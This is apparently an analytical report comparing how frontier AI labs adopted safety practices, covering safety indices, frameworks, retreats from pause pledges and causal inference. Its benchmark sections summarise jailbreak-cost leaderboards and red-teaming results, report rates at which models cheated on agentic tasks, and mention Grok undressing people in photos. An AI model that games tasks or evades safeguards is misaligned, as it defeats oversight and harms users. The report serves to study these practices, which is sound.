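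Meta is the only comparison lab in the study, since the others never signed the commitments. Three of its ten misses were on protecting model weights from theft, which matters less for a company that was giving away its best models' weights. On the study's indicators, then, Meta was close behind Google. OpenAI and Anthropic differed from all the others, including Google, on indicators closer to the early safety teams' concerns. Only those two companies had red-teamed for every risk the commitments named, and only they had agreements giving a government institute direct access to their models.

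Documents can also raise a company's score considerably. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Eight months after the study's cut-off date, Reuters reported on Meta's guidelines for romantic chats with children.

The second study is about safety frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, then came a gap, with Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. The median was 18%.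 (The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.)

One point between Meta and Google DeepMind is nothing, but Meta led the whole field on some important criteria:

- It scored highest for modelling how a risk could turn into harm (41%), because it published scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. xAI came next with 31%.
- It scored highest for setting out how much risk it would accept (22%). On the simplest version of this criterion, a description in words, Meta got 75% and Google DeepMind 10%.
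- It was among the best at explaining how it would look for new kinds of risk after release.

Google DeepMind lost points for noncommittal wording, such as promising updates "if deemed necessary". Meta scored 15% on governance, against 49% for Anthropic, and 10% on securing its models. So Meta described dangers in more detail than a lab that had studied them for years, but was much vaguer about who would act on them.

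Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks as written, and a company may not follow its own. They point out that xAI's draft framework set limits on dangerous abilities, that Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking when it came out in July 2025, and that the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained those limits. The assessment is also partly out of date, because Anthropic, Meta and xAI have since issued new frameworks.

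### How the models behave

Researchers can test models directly, without relying on what companies publish. The table gives results from November 2025 on two tests run by Stanford researchers, with 1 as the best score. AIR-Bench covers the risks named in government rules and company policies, and HarmBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests. The AIR-Bench scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), and the HarmBench scores come from its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

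| Developer | AIR-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3 235B) | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Meta (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Z.ai (GLM-4.5-Air) | 0.55 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| xAI (Grok 4) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly lead, but Google does not. On AIR-Bench, its model did about as well as Meta's and worse than Alibaba's. HarmBench is one of five tests in a broader safety average. The six companies tested ranged only from 0.84 to 0.98 on that average because nearly every model did well on the other four tests, so the average alone makes the gap look almost closed.

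In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the American research group that also tested DeepSeek's safeguards, found the same split among newer models. In July 2026 it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards against help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A method counted as reliable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

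| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for estimating what an attack costs. FAR.AI also says that withstanding its attacks does not certify a model as secure, because it tried only a sample of the possible attacks. The test covered only four models, and xAI was the only comparison lab included, so the test shows little about those labs as a group.

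Google's newer models still trail OpenAI's in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan runs on new models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In results from November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

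Gray Swan also measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The difference between the two Google models is larger than the difference between Neon and OpenAI's best, so knowing which company made a model only roughly predicts how often it cheats.

However, the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a company that sells security products, rank Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Two other Claude models rank first and second, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max is sixth with 92.31. xAI may have fixed much of what FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5, or F5's test may be easier. Either way, comparison labs can evidently score close to the leaders on some security tests.

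### The effect of open weights

Tests like these make it easier to assess Mistral's complaint that graders penalise open-weight developers. Several of the comparison labs release the weights of their best or nearly best models, which people can run without the developer's filters, while the early-team labs keep their flagship models closed. A test can therefore find a difference between the groups that comes from how they distribute their models rather than how well they trained them.

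*Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index on 1 December. The index combines five tests of whether models refuse requests for widely condemned kinds of help while still answering harmless ones, and it gives more weight to the refusals. The company tests closed models through the developers' own services and open-weight models on its own computers, without safety filters.

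That is unfair to Mistral as a measure of how safe a customer's chatbot will be, but it reasonably reflects what a malicious person could do. Artificial Analysis also charts the open-weight models separately, so readers can compare them with one another.

Open-weight models do seem to do worst on safety in practice. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents, apparently run by Gray Swan. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest that November, which tested 24 models, attacks succeeded most often against one of Nvidia's Nemotron models (11.4% of attempts) and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

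But openness can't explain the whole gap. Grok 4, a closed model, had the lowest scores in the November 2025 table, while the Qwen3 model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro had open weights. Releasing weights is also a safety decision, and a measure of safety should reflect that.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The early-team labs' lead would mean more if their standards were stable, but all three have weakened the most demanding promise in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds:

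- Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.
- Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta changed the wording of its responses to high and critical risk in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's revision.

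One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The pledges had never been very firm. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50%, although the researchers called xAI's commitment heavily hedged. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI already had clauses allowing them to take account of rivals' weaker safeguards.

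The argument for such clauses is serious. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the danger arises anyway, and the careful company has less influence over it. But every company can reason this way about the others, and then the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for what competitors do.

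Within days of each other in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow down or pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each proposal depends on several well-funded companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. A company can still hold back a product without a firm pledge, as OpenAI did when it cancelled a release in September, but outsiders then have no rule to hold it to.

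The index barely reflects this weakening. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though one reviewer specifically criticized its retreat. Its framework is still the most detailed, and the reviewers evidently gave that more weight than the loss of the pledge.

### Do the indices favour companies that publish a lot?

One objection is that the early-team labs do well because they helped invent the practices the indices count. The Future of Life Institute's index has a domain for safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one. Another of its six domains is existential strategy, which the institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Two of the index's indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists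 agree that it is safe. Those indicators measure a company's relations with its graders more than its safety.

The survey also matters because it supplies evidence that isn't public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, and the other four companies ranked lowest. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that taking part "shows that they care". It may, but it also gives reviewers more evidence to credit. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little.

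A critic could add that Chinese companies report much of their safety work to the regulator rather than the public. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. In 2025 the reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices those rules had produced, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. By 2026 the institute said that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. So the rules earned the companies some credit, but perhaps less than they deserved, since customers don't much care whether a chatbot is safe because of a law or because of the company's convictions.

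Chinese companies also do some things that don't appear in the documents. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Z.ai, which has no framework and so was not in that study, let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, according to the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. DeepSeek gave Concordia AI similar freedom in 2026.

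The objection is weakest in risk assessment, one of the domains with the widest gap. No binding Chinese rule requires tests for catastrophic risks, so the reviewers could not have overlooked compliance with one. The objection is also weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they lead in most tests of model behavior too, and published documents don't count toward those scores.

The objection that higher safety scores don't always mean safer models is much stronger against Google DeepMind. Its overall score is more than twice Alibaba's, but its model scored lower than Alibaba's on AIR-Bench, and FAR.AI got past its safeguards almost as cheaply as xAI's. Part of Google DeepMind's lead over the comparison labs comes from research, policies and reports, which are valuable but don't directly protect anyone from a model that gives dangerous help.

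The index is also six months old and leaves out Tencent. Much of the Chinese safety work came after its June cut-off, as did xAI's latest framework and Mistral's staged release of Large 4. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment predates Concordia's report. If the reviewers had graded the companies in December, DeepSeek would probably have passed in risk assessment, but one outside assessment published months after a model's release would not have raised its grade close to the C+ of the early-team labs.

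## Did each practice spread from the early-team labs, or arise on its own?

Rankings cannot show whether Meta copied a practice from OpenAI or would have developed it alone. To judge that, it helps to ask who introduced each practice, whether they worked on safety, and whether any developer without safety staff came up with it independently.

The five practices have different histories. Safety researchers developed the modern form of training with human feedback and devised safety frameworks. Red-teaming and safety reporting came from computer security and AI ethics, and Meta was doing some of both before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outside testing is partly an old security practice, but the comparison labs were slow to use it to check models for dangerous abilities.

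### Training with human feedback

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic), published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a reward model to predict the person's choices, then trained the robot to earn a high score from that model. The robot learned the flip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers were motivated by safety, because it is hard to write down exactly what people want, and an AI system that pursues a badly written goal may do harm.

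OpenAI then applied the method to language, first to tasks such as summarising and later to following instructions. In March 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. It released ChatGPT eight months later.

Other researchers used parts of the method too. In 2009 Brad Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, trained a program to play Tetris using a person's approval and disapproval. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained a summarising model on human ratings. Separately, Meta researchers described a chatbot in 2019 that asked dissatisfied users what it should have said and learned from their replies. In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3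 online, partly to collect such feedback.

Even without OpenAI's safety researchers, somebody would probably have trained a good chatbot on people's judgements within a few years. But nobody else had applied the whole method to a model as large as GPT-3, and BlenderBot 3 was a far weaker product than ChatGPT. The safety researchers seem to have brought the practice forward, perhaps by a year or two.

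In March 2023, Baidu and Z.ai said they were using human feedback to train their models, and Meta, Alibaba and xAI followed between July and November. Mistral trained a chat model on preferences in December 2023, and DeepSeek described doing so in January 2024. Both used direct preference optimisation, a simpler technique that needs no separate reward model. Stanford researchers had published it in May 2023, so by then a developer could learn the practice from a university. No pledge or law had called for any of these companies to train this way.

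Not all the developers adopted the technique for its original purpose. Meta trained one of its reward models specifically for safety, whereas Mistral apparently used preferences mainly to make its model more helpful.

### Red-teaming

American military planners used the term "red team" during the Cold War for the group that played the enemy in exercises. Since the 1970s, organisations have paid people to try to break into their computers. Microsoft set up a red team for AI systems in 2018. By 2020, Meta had a red team that attacked the models Facebook used to detect forbidden content.

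Chatbots gave companies another reason to red-team. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. In October 2020 Meta researchers described paying people to talk to a chatbot and provoke offensive answers, then using the conversations to train a safer one. DeepMind published its first paper on red-teaming language models more than a year later, in February 2022, and Anthropic published one that August, with nearly 39,000 attacks. Of the five practices, red-teaming is the clearest case of a comparison lab developing one independently of the early safety teams.

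The early teams' contribution was to widen the list of dangers that developers test for. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it, including specialists in biological weapons and in AI systems that resist control. Four months later, Meta's red team checked whether Llama 2 would help people with weapons. Meta took another three years to start testing for loss of control.

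By June 2026 only some companies had adopted all of the wider list, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of their reports on flagship models. The early-team labs and Meta had all tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, hack, or automate AI research. xAI had tested biology and hacking but reported nothing on AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no tests for dangerous abilities on the models the institute examined.

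A company can use a test without adopting the safety practice it belongs to, as Z.ai did. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to judge how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement, with no assessment of risk.

### Safety reporting

Safety reports grew out of "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues at Google proposed in 2018. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. The researchers worked on AI ethics and worried mainly that a model might work well on average but badly for some groups, such as women with dark skin. Google is the parent of an early-team lab, but the idea did not come from its advanced AI researchers.

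Meta seems to have been the first to use the name "system card". In February 2022 it published one explaining how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI used the name two months later for a report on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. In May 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT with a model card and the results of tests for bias and toxic language. So a company without an early safety team reported on the everyday harms of its language models ten months before GPT-4 was released.

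OpenAI's GPT-4 system card added the dangers that worried the company's safety staff. It described how an early version of the model had helped with requests about weapons, and what OpenAI had done about it. Publishing this was a commercial risk, but it did not hurt the product. Later reports from Anthropic, Google and Meta have much the same parts, so the early teams' influence is easier to see in what the reports cover than in whether companies published them at all.

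Outside these companies, reporting spread slowly. xAI published its first model card in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's, and only after critics had attacked it for releasing Grok 4 without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese labs acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically.

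### Safety frameworks

Safety researchers contributed more to the framework than to any other practice. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic published the first example, which it had developed with METR. Later that month METR published a more general proposal for other companies. METR had grown out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, so even the outside contribution came from people who had worked in the labs.

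Aviation, nuclear power and banking normally plan for accidents by setting limits in advance. An AI company could have borrowed the practice from them, but no comparison lab did. Meta's outcome-first framework is the closest to an independent design, and it came 17 months after Anthropic's.

METR lists twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of them from outside the early-team labs:

| Date published | Companies | Months after Anthropic |
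|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic | About 9 to 11 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, xAI (draft) | 17 |
| None by June 2026 | Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 33 and counting |

Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in the month of the Seoul deadline. When METR compared the existing frameworks in August 2024, only the three early-team labs among the sixteen original signatories had released detailed policies before making the pledge. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the summit. METR's list had reached twelve companies by its next edition, in March 2025, and had the same twelve in December 2025.

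Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government had already asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would add safeguards as models became more capable. Meta described its existing work but set no thresholds for dangerous abilities. It set them only after signing a pledge that called for thresholds and gave a deadline.

Every company on METR's list has signed the Seoul commitments. There are twenty signatories, including four that joined after the original sixteen, and Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not published a framework. Six of those eight are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks. So 60% of the signatories have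 a framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have none. Some of this difference must come from who chose to sign, since a company already planning a framework had little reason to refuse. But who chose to sign can't explain why so many companies finished their frameworks in the same few weeks.

Signing the pledge also did not guarantee fulfilling it. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project judged that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the pledge, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

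#### What the later companies left out

METR also records which elements each framework contains. All three early-team labs include every element in this table, while the other nine companies often leave out the demanding ones.

| Element of the framework | Companies outside the early-team labs that include it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 9 |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | 8 |
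| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 |

The most common elements are ones a company would want anyway. Stolen weights are a commercial loss as well as a danger, and customers expect safeguards. Companies have less reason to want commitments to halt development, which costs money, or to test thoroughly, which may reveal a reason to halt. The count can include an element that a framework covers in only one vague sentence, so it probably makes the weaker frameworks look better than they are.

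Cohere used the safety framework format to address its customers' concerns. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that only a minority of frameworks cover risks such as large-scale discrimination and child sexual exploitation. A company that sells to businesses has good reason to prevent these harms, but METR designed the frameworks for other risks.

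Companies also copied the outline of the frameworks more readily than their best parts. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would score about half the available marks, nearly three times the median. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Three others mentioned a similar role, and the other eight did not.

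Frameworks sometimes improved under pressure. In March 2025 METR found no conditions for halting a release in xAI's draft, but it found them in the final version, which xAI published after the criticism of Grok 4. It is harder to know how much of its framework a company follows. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), xAI reported that it had substantially implemented its framework, while OpenAI reported that its own was still in progress. Given what the institute's reviewers found at xAI the following summer, this difference probably reflects how the two companies answer surveys more than their safety work.

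### Outside testing before release

Companies have long paid outsiders to attack their products to find security flaws, and OpenAI let university researchers study GPT-2 before releasing the full version in 2019. The most important step for catastrophic risk came with GPT-4, when safety researchers at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center were involved in giving the Center early access to check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

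Among the comparison labs, only Meta named its outside testers in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026. It listed eight for Muse Spark, three of which (Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio) had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Apollo had tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro too. Meta could hire organisations that had learned the work at the early-team labs, so it did not have to invent its own way of testing. It did better than OpenAI in one respect, because its testers finished before the model went into wide use inside the company.

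Meta's list is weaker than it looks, however. One of the eight testers was Scale AI, in which Meta owns a 49% stake. Meta did not say whether it had financial ties to the others, or whether they could publish their findings freely. The early-team labs also keep some control over what is published. Google DeepMind has the final say over the summaries in its reports, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish details of their work on its unreleased models.

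xAI's report on Grok 4.1 named no outside testers. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing GLM-5, and the institute found no public mention of any from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. This changed in the autumn of 2026, when Mistral, Tencent and DeepSeek all used outside testers, although the results for Mistral and DeepSeek came too late to affect whether the public could use the model.

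### The delays side by side

The table shows the number of months between an early-team lab's first clear example of a practice and each comparison lab's. If a practice existed earlier in a milder form, as red-teaming did, the count starts from the version aimed at severe risks.

| Practice and starting point | Meta | xAI | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model with human feedback (OpenAI, March 2022) | 16 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
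| Red-teaming or testing for weapons and hacking (OpenAI, March 2023) | 4 | 29 | 43, hacking only | 44 |
| Safety report on a chat model (OpenAI, March 2023) | 4 | 29 | No full report | 30, eight months after the model |
| Safety framework (Anthropic, September 2023) | 17 | 17 for a draft, 23 for the final version | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| Outside testing for severe risks (OpenAI, March 2023) | 37 | 38, agreement with the US government | 43, before the weights only | 44, after release |

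The first row makes the new companies look slower than they were. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist in March 2022, and each had a chat model trained on preferences within about a year of its founding. For every other row, they had a public example to copy from their first months, so their youth explains less of the delay. DeepSeek's testing entries count only what it made public, and it may have tested privately much earlier.

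Meta's row is the most useful because Meta had the money and time to adopt every practice at once. It followed OpenAI by only four months on testing for weapons risks and on reporting, but by 17 months on a framework and 37 months on naming outside testers. Meta had already red-teamed chatbots and published model cards, so extending those practices took little work, but it had no similar head start on frameworks.

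### How the practices travelled

xAI's report on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, shows how far a company can get with published work alone. xAI tested the model's knowledge of weapons with WMDP, its hacking with Cybench and its honesty with MASK. The Center for AI Safety had helped to make two of these tests, and Stanford researchers had led the work on Cybench. A company with no meaningful safety team could therefore put together a respectable-looking report. But published tests come without anyone to decide what else needs testing or what a bad result should change, and xAI's reviewers found both of those missing.

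People carry knowledge between jobs, but not always knowledge of safety practices. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) reports that Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI platform development. Tencent later published a system card that was the most detailed safety document of any large Chinese developer. Yao would have seen at OpenAI how a system card fits into a release, which may have made Tencent's easier to produce. But he is known for his work on AI agents, not safety, and there is no public evidence that the card was his idea. Meta's hiring of safety staff through the Scale deal is a stronger example of practices spreading through hiring, since those people had built safety tests in their previous jobs.

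Companies can also pick up a rival's safety training by accident. In December 2023 a user found that Grok had refused a request because it would break OpenAI's usage policy. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had unintentionally included some in Grok's training data. Other developers deliberately train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A model learns to refuse from copied answers only if they include refusals, so a company that collects a rival's answers to coding problems gains coding skill but very little of the rival's caution.

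Chinese developers can also read what Western safety researchers write. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes 61 Chinese articles and posts, collected by a researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, about four Western essays on advanced AI, including one by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Of these sources, 85% reported the essays neutrally. Coverage of Amodei's essay and of another, "AI 2027", probably reached more than a million readers each. Editors often cut the passages about rivalry with China but kept the warnings about losing control of AI.

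This makes it unlikely that Chinese engineers had never heard of the risks. It is much weaker evidence that the essays changed what any company did, because Chinese labs had access to these ideas for years before they published tests for loss of control. The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI in 2025 is a better sign of direct borrowing, because it recommends two tests of biological knowledge made by American researchers, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

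Nonprofits helped companies write their frameworks. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), SaferAI's founder, Campos, describes how his organisation co-wrote G42's framework. METR offers to help any developer, and its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a fill-in-the-blank template that companies may copy without permission. A company no longer needs a safety team to produce a framework, so more companies can produce one, but their quality may suffer.

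#### From company policy to law

Law is the best-documented way that safety frameworks have spread from the early-team labs, and it has brought them to companies that would probably have ignored a research paper. Anthropic built its first policy around capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind used versions of the same idea. In 2025 the EU's Code of Practice asked companies to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do, and California's SB 53 required large developers to describe their thresholds. METR prints these passages beside the companies' own, and they are clearly similar.

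Some supporters of frameworks had hoped they would shape regulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, argued that voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for it. They conclude that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text as California's SB 53.

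SB 53 took effect 27 months after Anthropic published its policy. Under the law, California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Meta and xAI then rewrote their frameworks to fit the law. METR's template draws mainly on the EU Code and less on company policies. A company that copies the template today is therefore copying rules that lawmakers based partly on the policies of Anthropic and its early followers.

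The early safety teams did have influence through this route, but lawmakers were also responding to public worry about AI and might have written some kind of transparency law without Anthropic's example. They would have had to find the law's contents elsewhere, and the table of delays gives little reason to think Meta or xAI would have supplied them.

### Do practices spread only when they pay?

These histories suggest that companies adopt a practice without being pushed if it improves their products or protects their business, but adopt one aimed at rare catastrophes only when a pledge, a law or public alarm pushes them to.

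Human feedback fits this explanation well, since every comparison lab adopted it with no outside demand. Chatbot filters fit too, because businesses want them, while few have asked to read a safety framework. Mistral has published no such framework, but its Shieldstral classifier lets customers write their own rules as plain questions and get yes-or-no answers, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes.

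Rewards for finding faults are a sharper test, because companies have a commercial reason to reward reports of security flaws but mostly lack one for reports of safety problems. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding ordinary security flaws in its systems. It explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety issues. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against harmful biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar one. xAI's programme is much like those of its rivals but leaves out the part that deals with catastrophic risks.

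Several cases fit less well, though.

Neither a pledge nor customer demand explains why Meta tested whether Llama 2 would help with weapons. Counting Meta's fear of another scandal as alarm would make the pattern almost impossible to contradict, because any vague fear of embarrassment would then count.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework although no law required one. But a research institute has less to lose from strict limits than a company that sells models, so the case mainly shows that people in China could write such a document when commercial interests did not prevent it.

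Some Chinese companies may also do more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly run private tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had between 20 and 30 technical staff on safety teams and a written policy of telling regulators if a model passed the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. If these accounts are right, the pattern describes what companies publish better than what they test, and Western indices can largely miss a company's preparations for catastrophe.

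The other half of the pattern also has exceptions. Preventing ordinary abuse is worth the expense for a company, yet Mistral released its first chat model without moderation, and xAI let Grok undress real people in photographs until governments intervened. A company may skip a practice that would benefit it in the long run so that it can launch sooner.

Influence also did not always run from the early-team labs to the others. Meta released its free filter, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Google released a similar open-weight model, ShieldGemma, in July 2024, and OpenAI released one in October 2025. OpenAI had offered a filter as an online service since 2022, so the idea was not Meta's, but Meta gave away a filter that people could run on their own computers well before OpenAI did.

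Independent audits will be a useful test of the pattern, because the early-team labs have no established practice for others to copy. By June 2026, none of the nine companies in the institute's index had reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Anthropic's framework does promise outside reviews of whether the company follows its procedures. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and the White House accord calls for outside auditors sooner.

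## What can the comparison show about cause and effect?

The early-team labs adopted the more demanding safety practices before the comparison labs did, but that alone doesn't show that their safety teams were the reason. To see what would show it, start with a single lab. The effect of an early safety team on that lab is the practice it shows with the team minus the practice the same lab would show without one:

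effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y is any measure of a practice, such as a grade for risk testing or the number of months before a first safety framework. Y(1) is the value a developer would have with an early safety team, and Y(0) is the value it would have without one. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls these values potential outcomes and bases its treatment of causal inference on them.

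OpenAI hired safety researchers in 2016, so nobody can observe how it would have released GPT-4 without them. *Causal Inference When Counterfactuals Depend on the Proportion of All Subjects Exposed* (2017) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also describes the usual remedy, which is to use untreated subjects to estimate how the treated ones would have fared without treatment. Here, that means using Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers to estimate what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would have done if they had never hired safety staff.

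### Effect and selection

The stand-ins work only if the two groups would have behaved alike without any teams. If they would not, the gap between the groups has two parts:

gap = effect of the teams on the early-team labs + selection effect

The selection effect is what the early-team labs would have done without teams, minus what the comparison labs did without them. If we raise our guess about what the early-team labs would have done without teams by half a point, the estimated effect of the teams shrinks by half a point, the estimated selection effect grows by half a point, and the gap stays the same. Measuring the gap more accurately therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from each effect.

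Selection effects can be large enough to reverse a result. Ding reanalyses a well-known set of data on a job-training programme, in which the trainees earned about $8,500 less than people who had not taken the training. The trainees were poorer to begin with, and when Ding adjusts for their backgrounds, the estimated effect of the training becomes a gain of roughly $1,070. This adjustment relies on comparing many similar people. The nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index differ in age, size, country, business model and founders, so there are nearly as many differences to adjust for as there are labs.

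### What spillover does to the formula

The formula also assumes that a lab's practices depend only on whether that lab had a team. Statisticians call this "no interference", and *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) traces the assumption to a 1958 book by David Cox. The standard example of its failure is vaccination, because vaccinating one person can protect another. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens considers the assumption implausible in many settings. It is false for AI labs, which copy each other's tests, hire each other's staff and obey laws based partly on each other's policies.

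If developers influence one another, what Meta does without a safety team can depend on whether other developers, such as OpenAI, have one. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) makes the general point that the usual average effect is no longer well defined when units affect one another.

We can repair the formula by measuring everything against a world in which no lab had an early safety team:

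gap = total influence on the early-team labs + selection effect − spillover to the comparison labs

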